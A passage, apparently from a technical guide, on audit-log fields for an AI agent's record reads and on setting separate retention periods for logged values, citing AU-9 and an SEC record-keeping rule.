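| Digest of the previous entry, and a signature | Computed by the recorder | AU-9 |

The entries for the ten reads need the same fields, except that instead of values before and after, they list which parts of each record the agent read. If one query returns ten records, a single entry can cover them all if it lists every record number.

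Each stored value needs its own deletion date because retention periods differ. The SEC's rule requires firms to keep many records for three or six years and, during that time, to be able to recreate the original if a record is altered. A copy of a web page that the same agent read may not need to stay in the log for more than a few weeks.
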